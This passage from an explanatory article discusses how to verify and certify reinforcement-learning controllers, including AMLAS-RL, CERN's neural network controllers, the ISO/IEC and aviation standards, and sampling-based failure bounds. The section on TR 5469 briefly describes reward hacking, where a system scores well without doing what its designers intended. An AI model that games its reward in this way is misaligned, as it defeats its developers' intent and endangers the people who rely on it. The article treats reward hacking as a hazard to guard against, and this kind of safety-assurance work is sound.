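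Written designs can contain mistakes too. The paper says the penalties are subtracted, but its formula gives them as −0.1 and −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed rewards the robot for a collision. There is a similar mistake in the formal properties. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as arrival, but the property meant to express SR1 requires code 2 with a probability of at least 0.6, which literally means that the robot must collide on most missions. These are probably errors in the write-up, since the trained robot mostly avoids the obstacle and the reported results match the intended meaning. But a programmer who followed the printed reward exactly would train a dangerous robot, and checking the code against the design would not reveal the error.

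### Checking the requirement apart from the reward

Because of problems like these, AMLAS-RL has the verification team judge the robot by what happens on its missions, whatever reward it earns. The requirement should be a statement about states and events that makes sense without knowing how the controller was made. For SR2, an engineer can add a counter k to the plant model, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each step in an unsafe zone. The requirement then becomes

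k ≤ 20 at every step,

which is an ordinary safety property of the kind that closed-loop tools accept. The counter doesn't have to be part of the reward or the policy's inputs.

Developers can also keep the reward and the safety requirements separate during training. In a constrained Markov decision process, the algorithm maximises the reward while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit. With a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.1, this expresses SR3 directly, and the extra reward from a shortcut cannot make up for exceeding the limit. For SR2, the cost must be 1 for each mission that exceeds 20 steps, since a limit on the expected number of steps would again restrict only the average. The trained policy may still exceed the limit, so it needs the same independent check.

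*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with separate steps for the algorithm's implementation, the reward and safety requirements, and the evaluation of the trained agent. In this US Army-funded work, a drone has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in every run under normal conditions, in 90% with a new type of obstacle and in 55% in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in heavy wind rose to 95%. The team doesn't report the number of runs, but the drop to 55% is large, and measuring the reward only in calm air would not have revealed it.

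### From requirements to properties at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are trying to apply these ideas to industrial equipment. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists several uses of neural networks there, including reinforcement learning for steering particle beams and a network that regulates a cooling tower.

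Fink and colleagues describe three specialists working in sequence. A safety engineer performs a risk analysis and writes a requirement, for instance that a temperature must never exceed 60 °C. A control engineer turns it into a specification for the particular system, and an expert in formal methods encodes the specification for a verifier. The three use different vocabularies and often need several rounds to agree on what the requirement means. Fink and colleagues want to build tools that the safety or control engineer can use directly.

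The encoding of a property can be indirect. For the cooling tower, one property was that the network can choose a fan speed within a certain range for at least one input. Verifiers normally prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers can test the opposite claim, that the fan speed is outside the range for every input. A counterexample is then the desired result, because it is an input for which the network chooses a speed in the range. A reader who saw only the verifier's output might think that the controller had failed.

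This is an open-loop property. For closed-loop requirements such as a stable temperature, Fink and colleagues consider Lyapunov and barrier functions attractive, but finding valid ones for large networks is still a research problem. They also see an advantage in checking the final code, which can catch errors introduced in translation, but in their experience general-purpose model checkers cannot handle large networks. The NeuroCodeBench results are consistent with this. They conclude that no single method covers all of CERN's needs.

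### Standards for industry

CERN's engineers also have no settled standard to follow. According to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems. The broadest international text on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A British catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the ISO/IEC text unchanged.

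TR 5469 sorts technology into three classes. Class I covers parts that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Within one controller, the C++ libraries that do the arithmetic can belong to Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III.

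The report also grades how the technology is used. A learned policy that makes safety decisions by itself falls into the most demanding level. The level drops if the policy only affects how often a conventional safety system has to step in. The lower level would probably apply to a network behind a verified shield, like those in the cruise-control and pendulum studies, which gives engineers a practical reason to build a shield.

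TR 5469 discusses reinforcement learning mainly as a source of two hazards. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. TR 5469 suggests using an independent system to check the claimed rewards. The other is unsafe exploration, which can cause harm if the learning system is connected to a dangerous process.

TR 5469 states that training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) take the place of a written specification. This leaves an engineer with no individual statements to trace each aspect of behaviour back to. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and reward play much the same role. TR 5469 describes coding standards as suitable for the libraries but "very difficult" to apply to the models, and formal verification as possible to some degree but "hardly possible for the whole AI system".

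Fink and colleagues write that TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 (an automotive specification) and ISO/IEC 24029 (on the robustness of neural networks) recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. For TR 5469, at least, that claim is stronger than the document's own assessment of what is feasible.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, a successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all types of AI technology unless otherwise specified, so reinforcement learning is included. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

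### Standards for aviation

Aviation has the strictest tradition of tracing code to requirements, and its standards bodies have been cautious about machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which coordinates with EASA, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. Their presentation to the US aviation authority, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment and excludes functions at assurance levels A and B, the two most critical.

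The ACAS Xu networks would meet the condition on learning, because they learned from a table of correct answers. The docking and cruise-control networks would not, even though their weights stay fixed in operation, because they learned by trial and error. The committee postponed this method, reinforcement learning, to a second issue.

The committee accepts that nobody can trace the inner workings of a trained model directly to functional needs. It therefore treats the model and the data processing around it as a single unit for assurance. Engineers trace requirements as far as this unit, then rely on data quality, a controlled development process and measured performance. The committee even equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. This approach is workable for code that holds only weights, but it makes the evidence about what happens inside the unit largely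 statistical.

The committee originally aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due by the end of the year. A separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, will analyse the gaps in the standard. Until then, the committee has no agreed standard that covers how a learned flight controller was trained.

### Sampling and proof

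If the evidence is statistical, someone has to decide how much is enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator first publicly set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it must hold. The developer then shows by sampling that the system stays below the limit. They argue that formal verification cannot replace this step, because it fails on networks with more than a few thousand neurons and needs access to the weights. Access to the weights can be a problem for an outside inspector, but a manufacturer verifying its own controller already has them.

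The RoMA method randomly disturbs one input many times and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after a transformation if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a danger threshold. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average.

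Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for failure rates of a few per cent, but little evidence that it is accurate near 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit they take from aviation and propose for an automatic braking system. If the 1% means percentage points, as in another of their comparisons, the error could be ten million times the limit. Under a normal distribution, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples can't test the distribution there, so the result depends on it remaining normal that far out. The braking example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

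The number of samples is a further obstacle. To bound an average to within t at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²).

For t = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or 73,000 years at a million per second. A simpler test needs only 4.6 billion independent samples. If none of them fails, the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. This is feasible when each sample is a single run of a small network, but bounding the failure rate per hour of operation would take 4.6 billion simulated hours without a failure.

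RoMA also measures wrong outputs for disturbed inputs, an open-loop property. To certify a closed-loop requirement by sampling, the developer has to sample whole missions, as the robot's verification team did.

Sampling has clear advantages for a requirement like SR1, which is about probability. Enough random missions can test it directly, whatever the size of the network. A proof suits a requirement that allows no exceptions, and it can rule out rare failures that sampling would miss, like those of the VIPER tree for CartPole. That tree's failure rate is low but still more than 100 times the aviation limit.

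A proof and a statistical result both depend on an accurate model of the plant, but the statistical result also depends on how often each situation occurs. When the robot's missions began near the obstacle, its average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 steps to 23.5 with the same weights. An operator who moves the robot to a more crowded site would therefore have to repeat the sampling, but a proof would still apply if it covered every layout of the new site.
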